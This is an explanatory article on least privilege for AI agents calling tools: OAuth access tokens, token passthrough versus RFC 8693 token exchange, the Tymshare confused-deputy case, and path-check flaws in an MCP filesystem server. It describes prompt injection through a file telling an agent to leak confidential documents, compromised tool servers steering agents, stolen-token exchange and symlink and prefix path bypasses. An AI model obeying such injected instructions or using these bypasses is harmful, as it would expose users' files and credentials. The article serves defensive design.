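# Least privilege, token passthrough and token exchange in AI agents' access to tools

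## Agents, tool servers, access tokens and scopes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A language model only produces text, so to read a file, send an email or query a database, the agent sends a request to a tool server, a program that offers such operations to agents. Each request requires some authority, which may be permission to open a folder, a secret key, or an access token (a credential that the caller presents with the request). Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job requires. Engineers applied it to operating systems and web services long before language models existed. It is harder to apply to agents because somebody usually has to grant the authority beforehand, while the model picks its calls as it works, partly in response to text that strangers wrote.

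Tool servers often do not hold the data themselves, so they need authority to call another service, the downstream API (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). A server can forward the token it received from the agent (token passthrough), or it can exchange that token for a new, narrower one at the service that issues tokens (token exchange). This choice strongly affects how much an attacker gains by breaking into one tool server.

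Much of the recent work on the problem concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to find and call tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched it in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Download counts include automated builds, so they are a poor measure of how many people are involved. Developers created 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in the review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), and a growing share of those tools take actions.

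### One request, hop by hop

Suppose that Maya asks a desktop assistant to summarise a project folder. The folder sits in her company's cloud storage, and the assistant gets at it through a document server, which is a tool server that speaks MCP. The document server in turn calls a storage API. The company also runs a payroll API. Maya's request has nothing to do with payroll, but the payroll API accepts tokens from the same authorization server, the service that authenticates the parties, asks for consent and issues access tokens. Once the assistant has its token, the request goes like this:

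1. Maya, already logged in to the assistant, types her request. The assistant puts it in front of the model together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured call, in effect "list this folder and read its files". It presents no credential. The only check at this point is the assistant's own: it can apply a policy or ask Maya to approve.
3. The assistant hands the call to an MCP client, a component inside it, and the client sends the call to the document server with an access token in the header. The document server checks the token.
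4. The document server asks the storage API for the files and presents a second credential. The storage API checks that one.
5. The text of the files travels back to the assistant, which adds it to what the model reads next. Nobody presents a credential on the way back, and the checks on the token reveal nothing about whether the text is safe to act on.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the program that runs the model and its clients the "host". Each client talks to exactly one server. The host keeps the full conversation, so the document server should receive only what it needs for its own call.

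The credentials in steps 3 and 4 normally follow OAuth, a family of standards for giving an application limited access to somebody's account. Before OAuth, people commonly gave the application their password. The application then had far more access than it needed, and the owner could not cut off one application without changing the password and so cutting off all of them (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). OAuth replaces the password with a token and separates four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, which here is Maya, even though her employer owns the files. The client is the application that requests access on her behalf. The authorization server issues the token. The resource server holds the protected data and accepts or refuses the token.

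The document server plays two of these roles in a single request. It is a resource server to the assistant, whose token it must check, and a client to the storage API, for which it needs a token of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this separate token for the downstream service and forbids the server from passing along the one it received. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes a nearly identical case, in which an assistant fetches a board deck from a company file store, and attributes many reasoning errors to treating the MCP server and the authorization server as one. The authorization server decides who gets a token and for what, while the MCP server checks whether that token is good for the current call.

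When the assistant first contacts the document server, it has no token and does not need to know where to get one. Its client sends the request without a token, and the server refuses it with the HTTP status 401 and a header that points to its authorization server. The header can also name the permission required, which is `files:read` in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The client opens a browser window, Maya logs in at the authorization server and consents, and the client receives a short-lived code, which it redeems for an access token. Redeeming the code is an ordinary OAuth step, distinct from token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines. The client must name the server the token is for in both the consent request and the code redemption.

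### Inside an access token

To the client an access token is a string of characters with no meaning. Some tokens are only a reference that the receiving server looks up. Others carry their contents in readable form, with a signature that exposes any alteration. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised the contents of the readable sort. Decoded, the token that the assistant presents for Maya could look like this, with short names where a real token would normally have full addresses and long identifiers:

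```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "document-server",
  "client_id": "desktop-assistant",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1785312000,
  "exp": 1785315600,
  "jti": "7f3c91"
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the person the client acts for, and it limits whose data the request can touch. When a program acts on its own behalf, the subject is the program. The audience, `aud`, is the one service that should accept the token. A server that does not find its own identifier there must reject the token, so the payroll API will reject this one if it checks the audience. The expiry, `exp`, is a time in seconds, here one hour after the time of issue, `iat`. Servers may allow a few minutes' leeway for differences between clocks. The remaining fields identify the issuer, the client program and the individual token.

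The scope limits what the holder may do, and it is the loosest of these limits. Each authorization server defines its own scope names, with no central registry, so `files:read` may mean one folder or every file that Maya can open. In the example it means every file. The token doesn't allow writing or deleting, but it still gives access to much more than the single folder the task concerned.

All of these limits take effect only if the server that receives the token checks them, because the signature only protects the fields from tampering. The current OAuth guidance, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), requires every resource server to verify on every request that the token was meant for that server. If the token is restricted to particular actions and resources, the server must also verify that it covers the requested action on the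 requested resource. If the payroll API verified only the signature and the expiry, it would accept the token above. The assistant can't make these checks instead, since Bertocci's profile forbids clients to inspect a token's contents because the format might change at any time.

If the second token, the one for the storage API, identifies only the document server, the storage API cannot distinguish a request for Maya from a request for the finance director, and the document server alone has to keep their files apart. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* argues that the original user's identity has to reach the downstream service, and suggests token exchange as a standard way to do this.

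### Keys, refresh tokens, and where the server runs

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token as one that any holder can use exactly as the rightful holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Stack Overflow compares it to a car key. A sender-constrained token works only for a caller that can also prove knowledge of a secret, and Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend it as a defence against theft.

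Short lifetimes limit the damage from a lost bearer token, but users would have to log in again each time a token expired. To avoid this, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. Someone who steals a refresh token can therefore obtain a long series of access tokens. For applications that cannot keep a secret, such as a desktop assistant, MCP requires the authorization server to rotate refresh tokens, replacing them as they are used.

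A static API key is a cruder credential, a fixed string that a service gives to a developer. It often has no expiry date and works until somebody revokes it. Any limits on the key are stored in the service's own records, and many keys give access to everything in an account.

Which of these credentials a tool server uses depends a good deal on where it runs. A local MCP server is a process that the client starts on Maya's machine, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output (stdio) without authentication. Under the protocol, such a server should take its credentials from the environment, which in practice often means an API key in a settings file or an environment variable. Unless someone restricts it, the process can also open anything Maya's user account can. A remote server is an independent process that clients reach over HTTP, and it may serve many people at once. Authorization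 is optional in MCP even for remote servers, and Stack Overflow mentions one that provides public, read-only documentation without it. If a remote server does use the protocol's authorization, every request must include the token.

An attacker who takes over a local server gets access to one person's machine and keys, while a large company's remote server may receive tokens from thousands of employees in a day.

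### Three ways to lose control

In prompt injection, the failure specific to agents, somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *AgentGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a file named project_summary.pdf that contains an instruction to retrieve confidential documents from local storage and leak them. If Maya's folder held such a file, her assistant would open it to write the summary she asked for. Its next calls would carry valid tokens and pass every server's token checks. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with the user's authority. They count it as a variant of the confused deputy, the old problem of a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

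Taking over a tool server is a more conventional break-in. An attacker who runs code on the document server can read the tokens that arrive, use the server's own credential for the storage API, and change the answers the server sends to the agent. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) describes compromised tools whose output manipulates what the agent does next, so a server takeover can lead to prompt injection and spread to tools the attacker did not break into.

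A thief who has a token can use it without going through the model or the tool server. The token may leak from the client's storage, from a server's cache or log, or from a connection without proper encryption, and the thief's requests look legitimate to the service that receives them. Jones and Hardt distinguish replay, where the thief uses the token again at the same server, from redirect, where the thief uses it at a different server that wrongly accepts it as intended for that server. In Maya's case, the different server would be the payroll API.

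### Reach

These failures have different causes and call for different repairs, but one quantity allows a comparison of the harm they can do. The reach of a party is the set of operations on resources that it can carry out with the authority it holds or can obtain. In symbols, for a party p:

R(p) = { (o, r) : p can perform operation o on resource r }

Security writers often use "blast radius" for much the same idea. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, cites graph-based work that defines the scope of an impact as all the resources a subject can access in a graph of permissions. Reach also includes operations, because reading a payroll record and changing it cause different harms. The definition of reach includes "or can obtain" because the holder of a refresh token can get future access tokens, and a server that can exchange tokens can get new ones.

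Suppose the project folder holds 30 files, Maya can open 4,000, and the company stores 200,000. The task needs 30 pairs of operation and resource, one read for each file. The token with `files:read` allows 4,000. Anyone who steals it can read those 4,000 files for at most an hour or so and, if the payroll API fails to check the token's audience, can also do whatever that API lets Maya do. If the document server holds a static key that can read, write and delete every file in the company, an attacker who takes over the server has 600,000 pairs for as long as the key works. Least privilege here means reducing the 4,000 and the 600,000 toward 30.

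A misled agent can misuse its access to every connected server, because it can present each token to the server meant to accept it. Audience checks therefore do not prevent this misuse. Narrower scopes and fewer connected tools reduce that access, but they do not stop the agent from being misled. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that scoped credentials limit the damage from a compromised agent but do not prevent injected instructions from steering it.

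Reach is an upper bound that weights every pair equally, although one salary file may matter more than a thousand lunch menus. Even a small reach can allow a leak. An assistant that can read only the 30 project files and send one email can send those files to a stranger.

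## Least privilege, the confused deputy and the token exchange standard, 1975 to 2020

Saltzer and Schroeder gave least privilege its classic wording in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a paper on how a computer shared by many users could control who reads and changes what. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent can print the passenger list. Police who want the list therefore have to ask someone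 with the authority to decide.

Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A system that follows it needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of the common shortcut of checking once and remembering the result, because remembered results must be updated whenever the authority changes. An access token is such a remembered result. The authorization server checks Maya's rights once and signs a token that lasts an hour. If her manager removes her from the project ten minutes later, a service that relies on the token alone will keep serving files to her for another fifty minutes.

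The paper also discusses how to determine whether a user called O'Hara could access file X. Checking his current access is not enough, because he may be able to change the file's permissions, or change who may change them, and so on at each higher level. For the same reason, the definition of reach includes authority that a party can obtain.

To apply these principles, somebody has to know what the job is. The developer of a phone app knows, and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed program to analyse. If a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, the agent needs to open that page and write in one box. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the agent no longer needs to write.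 Nobody could have listed the permissions for either request before the user typed it.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but it does not settle which authority the program should use when it has several. The confused deputy takes its name from a case where this caused trouble. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, calls it a nearly true story, with inessential details changed. It happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this,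 they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and supplied it as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

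Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had a right to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned against access rules that work by exclusion, since a mistake in such a rule tends to let people in unnoticed. Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence, which made it wrong.

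He wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", with one authority from the customer who ran it and another from the licence. It needed the customer's authority to write debugging output and the licence to write statistics, but a request to open a file did not indicate which one applied. The operating system therefore checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, which it was.

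A narrower licence would have reduced the damage without fixing the flaw. If the staff had allowed the compiler to write to STAT but to no other file in SYSX, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. Hardy reminds readers who want to try their own solution that STAT needs protection too.

Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing for each request between its own authority and the customer's. An attempt to open BILL with the customer's authority then failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority to use things other than files.

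Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may use the object named in it. They contrast ticket-oriented systems with list-oriented ones, which keep a list of authorised users for each object. In a ticket-oriented compiler, the staff would supply a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file instead of typing its name. Each capability both identifies a file and authorises the compiler to write to it, so the compiler doesn't need to check whether a file name is safe. A customer without a capability for BILL would have nothing to hand over. A modest version of the idea is in daily use. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, gives the example of a file descriptor, which a program uses to read and write one particular open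 file.

Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, and that they ran very well. He gives no measurements and was an architect at the company behind one of these systems, KeyKOS, but his diagnosis does not depend on these claims.

Maya's document server is in the same position as the compiler if it calls the storage API with a static key to every file in the company. If she requests a file in the finance director's folder, or a hidden instruction leads her assistant to request it, the storage API accepts the key and returns the file unless the document server's own code blocks the request first.

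### What scopes left open

OAuth 2.0 gave web services a standard way to practise least privilege. The client lists the scopes it wants, each of which adds to its access, and Hardt advises it to request the minimum. The authorization server can grant less access than the client requested, but must then tell the client which scopes it granted.

A bearer token resembles a capability, since whoever presents it gets access and an outsider cannot forge it. But the scope `files:read` specifies only a kind of access, without identifying a particular object as a capability would. Maya's assistant still has to send the folder's name separately, as Tymshare's customers sent a file's name. OAuth therefore separates an object's name from the authority to access it, which Hardy wanted to combine.

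The 2012 standards also did not require a token to state where it could be used. Hardt allows several resource servers to accept tokens from one authorization server. To prevent redirect, the use of a stolen token at the wrong service, Jones and Hardt recommend that the token name its audience. This recommendation is a "SHOULD", which allows exceptions, unlike a "MUST". A token with the scope `read` and no audience could therefore comply with the standard, and the payroll API could not determine from the token that it was meant for another service.

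The client had no standard way to tell the authorization server where it planned to use a token. Some developers put the destination into the scope. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) describes this as awkward, because a scope typically describes what access the client wants and not where it will use it. Other developers invented their own parameters. The standard, RFC 8707, replaces these with a common parameter called `resource`, which holds the address of the target service. The client can send it when it asks for consent and again when it asks for a token. The authorization server then writes the audience into the token, or returns the error `invalid_target` if it doesn't know or accept the target.

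One example in the standard shows how a single consent can produce two narrow tokens. A user allows an application to use her calendar and her contacts, which are on different services. The application redeems its authorization code for a token with the scope `calendar`, valid only at the calendar service. Later it uses its refresh token to get a second token with the scope `contacts`, valid only at the contacts service. Neither service can use the token it receives to access the other. The refresh token still covers everything the user consented to, so anyone who could steal and use it could get both tokens.

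Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name one resource at a time. If a bearer token has several audiences, any service that receives it can present it to the others, so the user has to trust them all. Clients should also give the most specific address that covers the API they need. Where one host serves many customers, the address should identify the customer, or one customer could use a token to access another's data.

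A smaller gap remains. Restricting the audience is again a "SHOULD" for the authorization server, and the resource server has to check the field. An audience also often names a tenant or some other logical entity, with no predictable relation to a service's address. As *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a draft extension to OAuth, points out, a client therefore cannot rely on the audience to tell whether a token will work at a given service.

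An audience restriction also makes it harder for a tool server to call other services on a user's behalf. If Maya's token is issued only for the document server and the storage API checks audiences, the document server cannot use that token to fetch her files. It needs a second token that the storage API accepts and that still identifies Maya.

### Trading one token for another

RFC 8693 defines a way to get that second token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published it in January 2020, a month before RFC 8707. Businesses already had an older protocol for trading tokens, WS-Trust, which used the more cumbersome XML format. The new standard needs only an ordinary web request and a JSON reply. A server that has just received a token takes on the role of client, sends the token to the authorization server, and asks for a different one to use at the next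 service. These are the parameters it can send:

| Parameter | Status | Content | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | required | a fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange | the fixed value |
| `subject_token` | required | a token for the party on whose behalf the client asks | Maya's token, as the assistant presented it |
| `subject_token_type` | required | the kind of token that is | access token |
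| `actor_token` | optional | a token for the party that will use the new token | a token for the document server itself |
| `actor_token_type` | required with an actor token, forbidden without one | the kind of token that is | access token |
| `resource` | optional | the address of the target service | omitted |
| `audience` | optional | the logical name of the target service | `storage-api` |
| `scope` | optional | the permissions wanted at the target | `files:read` |
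| `requested_token_type` | optional | the kind of token wanted | omitted, so the authorization server chooses |

The `resource` and `audience` parameters both identify the service where the client intends to use the token. The client can give an address in `resource` if it knows only where it will send its call, or a logical name in `audience` if it has agreed on one with the authorization server. It may use both parameters, and may repeat either to name several services.

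The assistant calls the document server with the token from the earlier example, to which the authorization server has here added one field, `may_act`:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "document-server",
  "client_id": "desktop-assistant",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1785312000,
  "exp": 1785315600,
  "jti": "7f3c91",
  "may_act": { "sub": "document-server" }
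}
```

The document server already has a token of its own, which it obtained by logging in to the authorization server as itself. It sends both tokens in one request. The version below has line breaks and plain colons for legibility, and words in capitals stand for long strings:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: company-authorization-server
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic DOCUMENT-SERVER-ID-AND-SECRET

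grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=MAYAS-TOKEN-FROM-THE-ASSISTANT
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=DOCUMENT-SERVERS-OWN-TOKEN
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=storage-api
&scope=files:read
```

A careful authorization server handles the request in this order:

1. It authenticates the document server by the identifier and secret in the header.
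2. It validates Maya's token and the document server's token, each by the rules for its type. If either is invalid, or its policy does not accept one of them, it answers `invalid_request`.
3. It decides whether the document server may act for Maya. The `may_act` field can settle this, since it names the party that has permission to do so.
4. It looks up its policy for the storage API. If it will not issue a token for that service, it should answer `invalid_target`.
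5. It chooses the scope, lifetime and format of the new token, and issues it.

Only the validation in step 2 is compulsory in every exchange, and Jones and colleagues let its criteria vary by token type. Engineers can easily get these criteria wrong. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) reports that in company deployments where an agent exchanges a user's token for one that works at a gateway, the most common misconfiguration is to check the incoming token against the wrong audience. The incoming token's audience is the party that holds it now, while the gateway is the target of the exchange. In Maya's case, the authorization server should check that the incoming token's audience is `document-server`. If it checks for `storage-api` instead, it will reject every legitimate request.

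When all is well, the authorization server replies:

```json
{
  "expires_in": 60,
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "access_token": "NEW-TOKEN-FOR-THE-STORAGE-API",
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

The `issued_token_type` field identifies the kind of token issued, and `token_type` specifies how the client should use it, in this case by simply presenting it. The reply can omit the scope only if it matches what the client requested. It usually doesn't include a refresh token, because the purpose is to swap one temporary credential for another, but it may include one for work that continues after the user has gone.

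Decoded, the new token reads:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "storage-api",
  "client_id": "document-server",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1785312040,
  "exp": 1785312100,
  "jti": "b05e2d",
  "act": { "sub": "document-server" }
}
```

The token lasts one minute, as in the standard's main example. It names the storage API in `aud` and Maya in `sub`, so the API can apply her permissions. If the document server uses this token to request the finance director's file, the storage API refuses because Maya cannot open it. The server makes its request on the authority of the person who asked, which is the result Tymshare wanted from switching hats.

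The new token reduces the number of permitted operations from 600,000 with the static key to 4,000. Limiting access to the 30 files in the project folder would require a scope that names the folder. Jones and colleagues leave the names and meanings of scopes to each service, so this works only if the storage API defines such a scope.

### Acting as Maya and acting for Maya

The `act` field in the new token reflects a choice between impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the document server receives a token that identifies Maya and names no actor. Jones and colleagues explain that, within the limits of that token, the service it sends the token to is in effect dealing with Maya. Under delegation, the document server keeps its own identity, and the token records that it is acting on her behalf.

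According to the examples in the standard, a client cannot get delegation by sending only a subject token. It must also send an actor token, and the authorization server still decides whether the new token names both parties. If the document server left the two actor lines out of its request, the new token would have no `act` field. The `client_id` field might still identify the program that obtained the token, but it would not show that Maya delegated anything.

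The company might let Maya delete her own files when she uses the storage service directly, but not want any tool server to delete them for her. With a delegation token, the storage API can allow Maya's own request and refuse the tool server's. It can also log that the document server read the file for Maya, which would help an investigator if somebody later broke into the document server.

Delegation can pass through several services. Suppose the storage API keeps old files in an archive service, and exchanges the token it received for one that works there. The relevant fields of the third token would be:

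```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "archive-service",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-api",
    "act": { "sub": "document-server" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the storage API as the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it names the previous actor. Maya remains the subject throughout. When the archive service decides whether to grant access, it must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are included only for information. The archive service therefore cannot refuse a request for having passed through the document server, even if the company has begun to suspect that server.

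The chain is a weaker record than it looks. The authorization server signs the finished token to protect it against changes, but does not sign the individual steps. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an analysis of the `act` claim, reports that an attacker with two or more genuine delegation tokens can combine steps from them into a history that never happened. If services follow the rule and ignore earlier actors, a false history would mostly mislead auditors, but a service that breaks the rule could also grant access based on that history. RFC 8693 also has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain from one exchange to the next. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six alternative profiles to fill this gap.

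The `may_act` field names a party that is permitted to act for the user, while `act` records a delegation that has already happened. In Maya's first token, `may_act` names the document server. If a different tool server obtained that token and tried to exchange it, the authorization server could compare that server's identity with the one in the field and refuse. The standard offers the field as one way to make this decision but does not require it.

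### Scopes multiplied by services

A single exchange can ask for several scopes at several services, and the result can be much broader than the client needs. The request means that the client wants every listed scope at every listed service. If S is the set of scopes and T the set of target services, the rights it asks for are the Cartesian product

S × T = { (s, t) : s in S and t in T }

and their number is the number of scopes times the number of services.

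Suppose a developer wants to save round trips and has the document server request `read`, `write`, `delete` and `share` at the storage, payroll and calendar APIs. Four scopes at three services make twelve pairs, among them `delete` at payroll. To summarise Maya's folder the server needs one pair, `read` at storage. (A pair here is a scope at a service, which is coarser than the pairs used to measure reach: `read` at storage still covers 4,000 files.)

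The request cannot specify different scopes for different services, such as `read` and `write` at storage but only `read` at the calendar. A developer who wants that combination has to request two tokens, one for each service. A single token with both scopes at both services would also allow `write` at the calendar. Distinctive scope names reduce the harm, since a payroll API that doesn't recognize `files:write` will presumably ignore it, but any service is likely to recognize plain names like `read` and `delete`.

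The broad token also has three audiences, so an attacker who breaks into the calendar API and copies the token can use it at payroll. Jones and colleagues advise clients to use discretion in how much they request, particularly in the number of services, and warn that authorization servers are more likely to reject very broad requests. A server can still grant one if its policy allows.

### What the standard leaves to the authorization server

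RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The `scope` parameter is optional, and the authorization server determines what the client gets under its own policy. In both of the standard's appendix examples, the new token has the same scopes as the old one and expires later. In the impersonation example, the old token expires at 1441910600 and the new one at 1441913610, about fifty minutes later.

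*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a client can even end up with more authority than an intermediary in the chain held. It proposes the rule Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ instead, under which the capabilities a party receives at each step are always a subset of those the previous party held. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for capability tokens, has a similar rule. An agent can pass on part of its authority to another agent, but the system treats a request that would widen that authority as malformed. Each time, the verifier checks the signature, the narrowing and the revocation status of every step.

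It would be hard to add a subset rule to token exchange in general. Maya's first token gives `files:read` at the document server, and her second gives `files:read` at the storage API. Neither set of permissions contains the other, because they apply to different services. Somebody has to decide which permissions at the storage API correspond to a given permission at the document server, and the two services may use different names. Within one company, the authorization server can hold that mapping. But RFC 8693 is meant for many kinds of deployment, including exchanges of tokens from outside issuers, and it leaves the trust model open.

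The original token also remains valid after the exchange, unless its type limits it to a single use. When the document server receives its one-minute token, Maya's original token is still valid for most of an hour. An attacker who controls the document server can exchange the original token repeatedly until it expires. The second token's short life therefore limits what a thief can do with a copy of that token, but does little against an attacker who controls the server.

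Revocation has the same weakness, because the exchange happens once and creates no tight link between the two tokens. If Maya reports her laptop stolen and the company revokes the assistant's token, a storage token that the document server has already obtained may continue to work. An authorization server can pass revocations on, but only some products and deployments do this. Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying dilemma in 1975: letting a user finish may expose sensitive data, while cutting off access at once may severely disrupt the work. The problem is fairly unimportant if the storage token lasts one minute, but it matters a good deal if the token lasts an hour, as in the standard's appendix.

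The most dangerous choice the standard leaves to each deployment is whether to authenticate clients. Jones and colleagues warn that without client authentication, anyone who has a stolen token can trade it for others. Suppose a thief copies Maya's first token from a log. The payroll API refuses the token because its audience is the document server. But if the authorization server accepts exchange requests from unidentified clients, and its policy doesn't stop them, the thief can exchange the token for one with the audience `payroll-api`, which will pass the payroll API's audience check.

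Client authentication stops a thief who has only the token. But an attacker who runs code on the document server will usually also find the server's client identifier and secret, and can then make exchange requests that look genuine. Whether that attacker can reach payroll depends on the authorization server's policy for the document server. That policy could be a single line that allows tokens only for the storage API, with the scope `files:read`, for at most one minute.

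## Local tool servers, folder limits and broad keys, late 2024 to mid-2025

The first MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol and let clients and servers negotiate their own schemes. This omission mattered less because the first tool servers ran on the user's own computer. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published on launch day, Willison (2024) described the first working version, in which the Claude desktop app started each server itself and communicated with it over stdio. A stranger on the internet therefore had no address to send a request to. A March 2025 revision added authorization rules for HTTP servers but advised local servers to take credentials from their environment instead (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

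An unrestricted local server can open anything Maya's account can, including her tax return, her saved browser sessions and the key files she uses to log in to other machines, even though she never granted it that access. Desktop systems have given programs their user's access for decades.

The agent itself has less access, since it can use only the operations the server offers as tools. A weather server with one tool gives the agent only forecasts. But the process behind that tool can still read the tax return, and so can anyone who takes over the process or persuades Maya to install a malicious server. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns of malicious packages and malicious start-up commands in a client's settings. If a client can install a local server in one click, it must first show the user the exact command and get approval.

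### Keeping a file server in its folder

Suppose Maya keeps a copy of the project folder on her laptop and uses Anthropic's filesystem server instead of the company's document server. To set it up, she adds a few lines to the desktop app's configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
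        "/Users/maya/project"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The last argument is an allowed directory, and Maya could add others after it. The Model Context Protocol set-up guide warns that the server runs with her user account's permissions, so it can perform any file operation she could perform by hand. Only the server's own code keeps it inside the project folder. The list of allowed directories doesn't restrict what the server can do inside them. Its tools can create, move and rename files as well as read them, so an assistant asked for a summary could also rearrange the 30 files. As a separate control, the desktop app asks Maya to approve each action.

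For every request, the server has to decide whether a path lies inside an allowed directory. This is harder than it looks, because a path is a piece of text and many different texts can lead to the same file. A safe check goes like this:

1. Write the path out in full from the top of the disk, and work out any `..`, which means "the folder above".
2. Ask the operating system for the real location, following every symbolic link. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects to another path.
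3. Compare the real location with the real location of each allowed directory, one folder name at a time.
4. Open the real location, and not the path that came in the request.

A lazier check asks only whether the requested path starts with the text of the allowed one. Take the folders `/Users/maya/project` and `/Users/maya/project-salaries`. They sit side by side, but the second name begins with all 19 characters of the first, so the lazy check lets it through. Here is how that check does on four requests:

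| Requested path | Real location | Starts with the allowed text? | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/Users/maya/project/plan.md` | the same | yes | yes |
| `/Users/maya/project-salaries/june.csv` | the same | yes | no |
| `/Users/maya/project/../taxes.pdf` | `/Users/maya/taxes.pdf` | yes | no |
| `/Users/maya/project/rates.csv`, a symbolic link | `/Users/maya/finance/rates.csv` | yes | no |

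Requiring a slash after `project` fixes the second row but not the third or fourth. For those, the server must resolve the requested path to its real location. It must resolve the allowed directory too. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so if Maya allowed `/tmp/project` and the server resolved only the requested paths, it would refuse every file in the folder.

A new file has no real location until somebody creates it, so the server has to resolve the parent folder and check that instead.

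Even after a program correctly checks a file's location, another program could swap a folder for a link before the file is opened. On Linux, a program can avoid this risk by opening the allowed directory once, then having the kernel (the core of the operating system) open files only beneath it and reject any path that leads out. The open directory then works much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

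### Two flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server

Anthropic's filesystem server got two of these steps wrong until July 2025. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's account of research at the security company Cymulate, dates the discovery of both flaws to 30 March 2025. Anthropic received the report the same day, acknowledged it on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July.

The first flaw, listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, was an incomplete path check. The server compared only the start of the path, so an attacker could list, read and write files in any neighbouring folder whose name began with the allowed folder's name. The flaw was rated 7.3 out of 10 for severity.

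The second, CVE-2025-53109, occurred even though the server checked symbolic links. It resolved each link and raised an error if the target lay outside the allowed directories. But the code that caught this error was meant for new files, which also cause an error because they don't exist yet. It handled both errors by checking the parent folder. For a link, this was the folder that held the link, which was allowed, so the server followed the link to the forbidden file.

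With both flaws, Beber could read and write anywhere the server's user account could. That access was also enough to run a program, because operating systems start programs at login from files that the user can write. The attack requires an attacker who can already direct the assistant and place a link on the disk. Beber placed the link from a second, weaker account on the same machine. On a single-user laptop, the attacker would need another way to place it.

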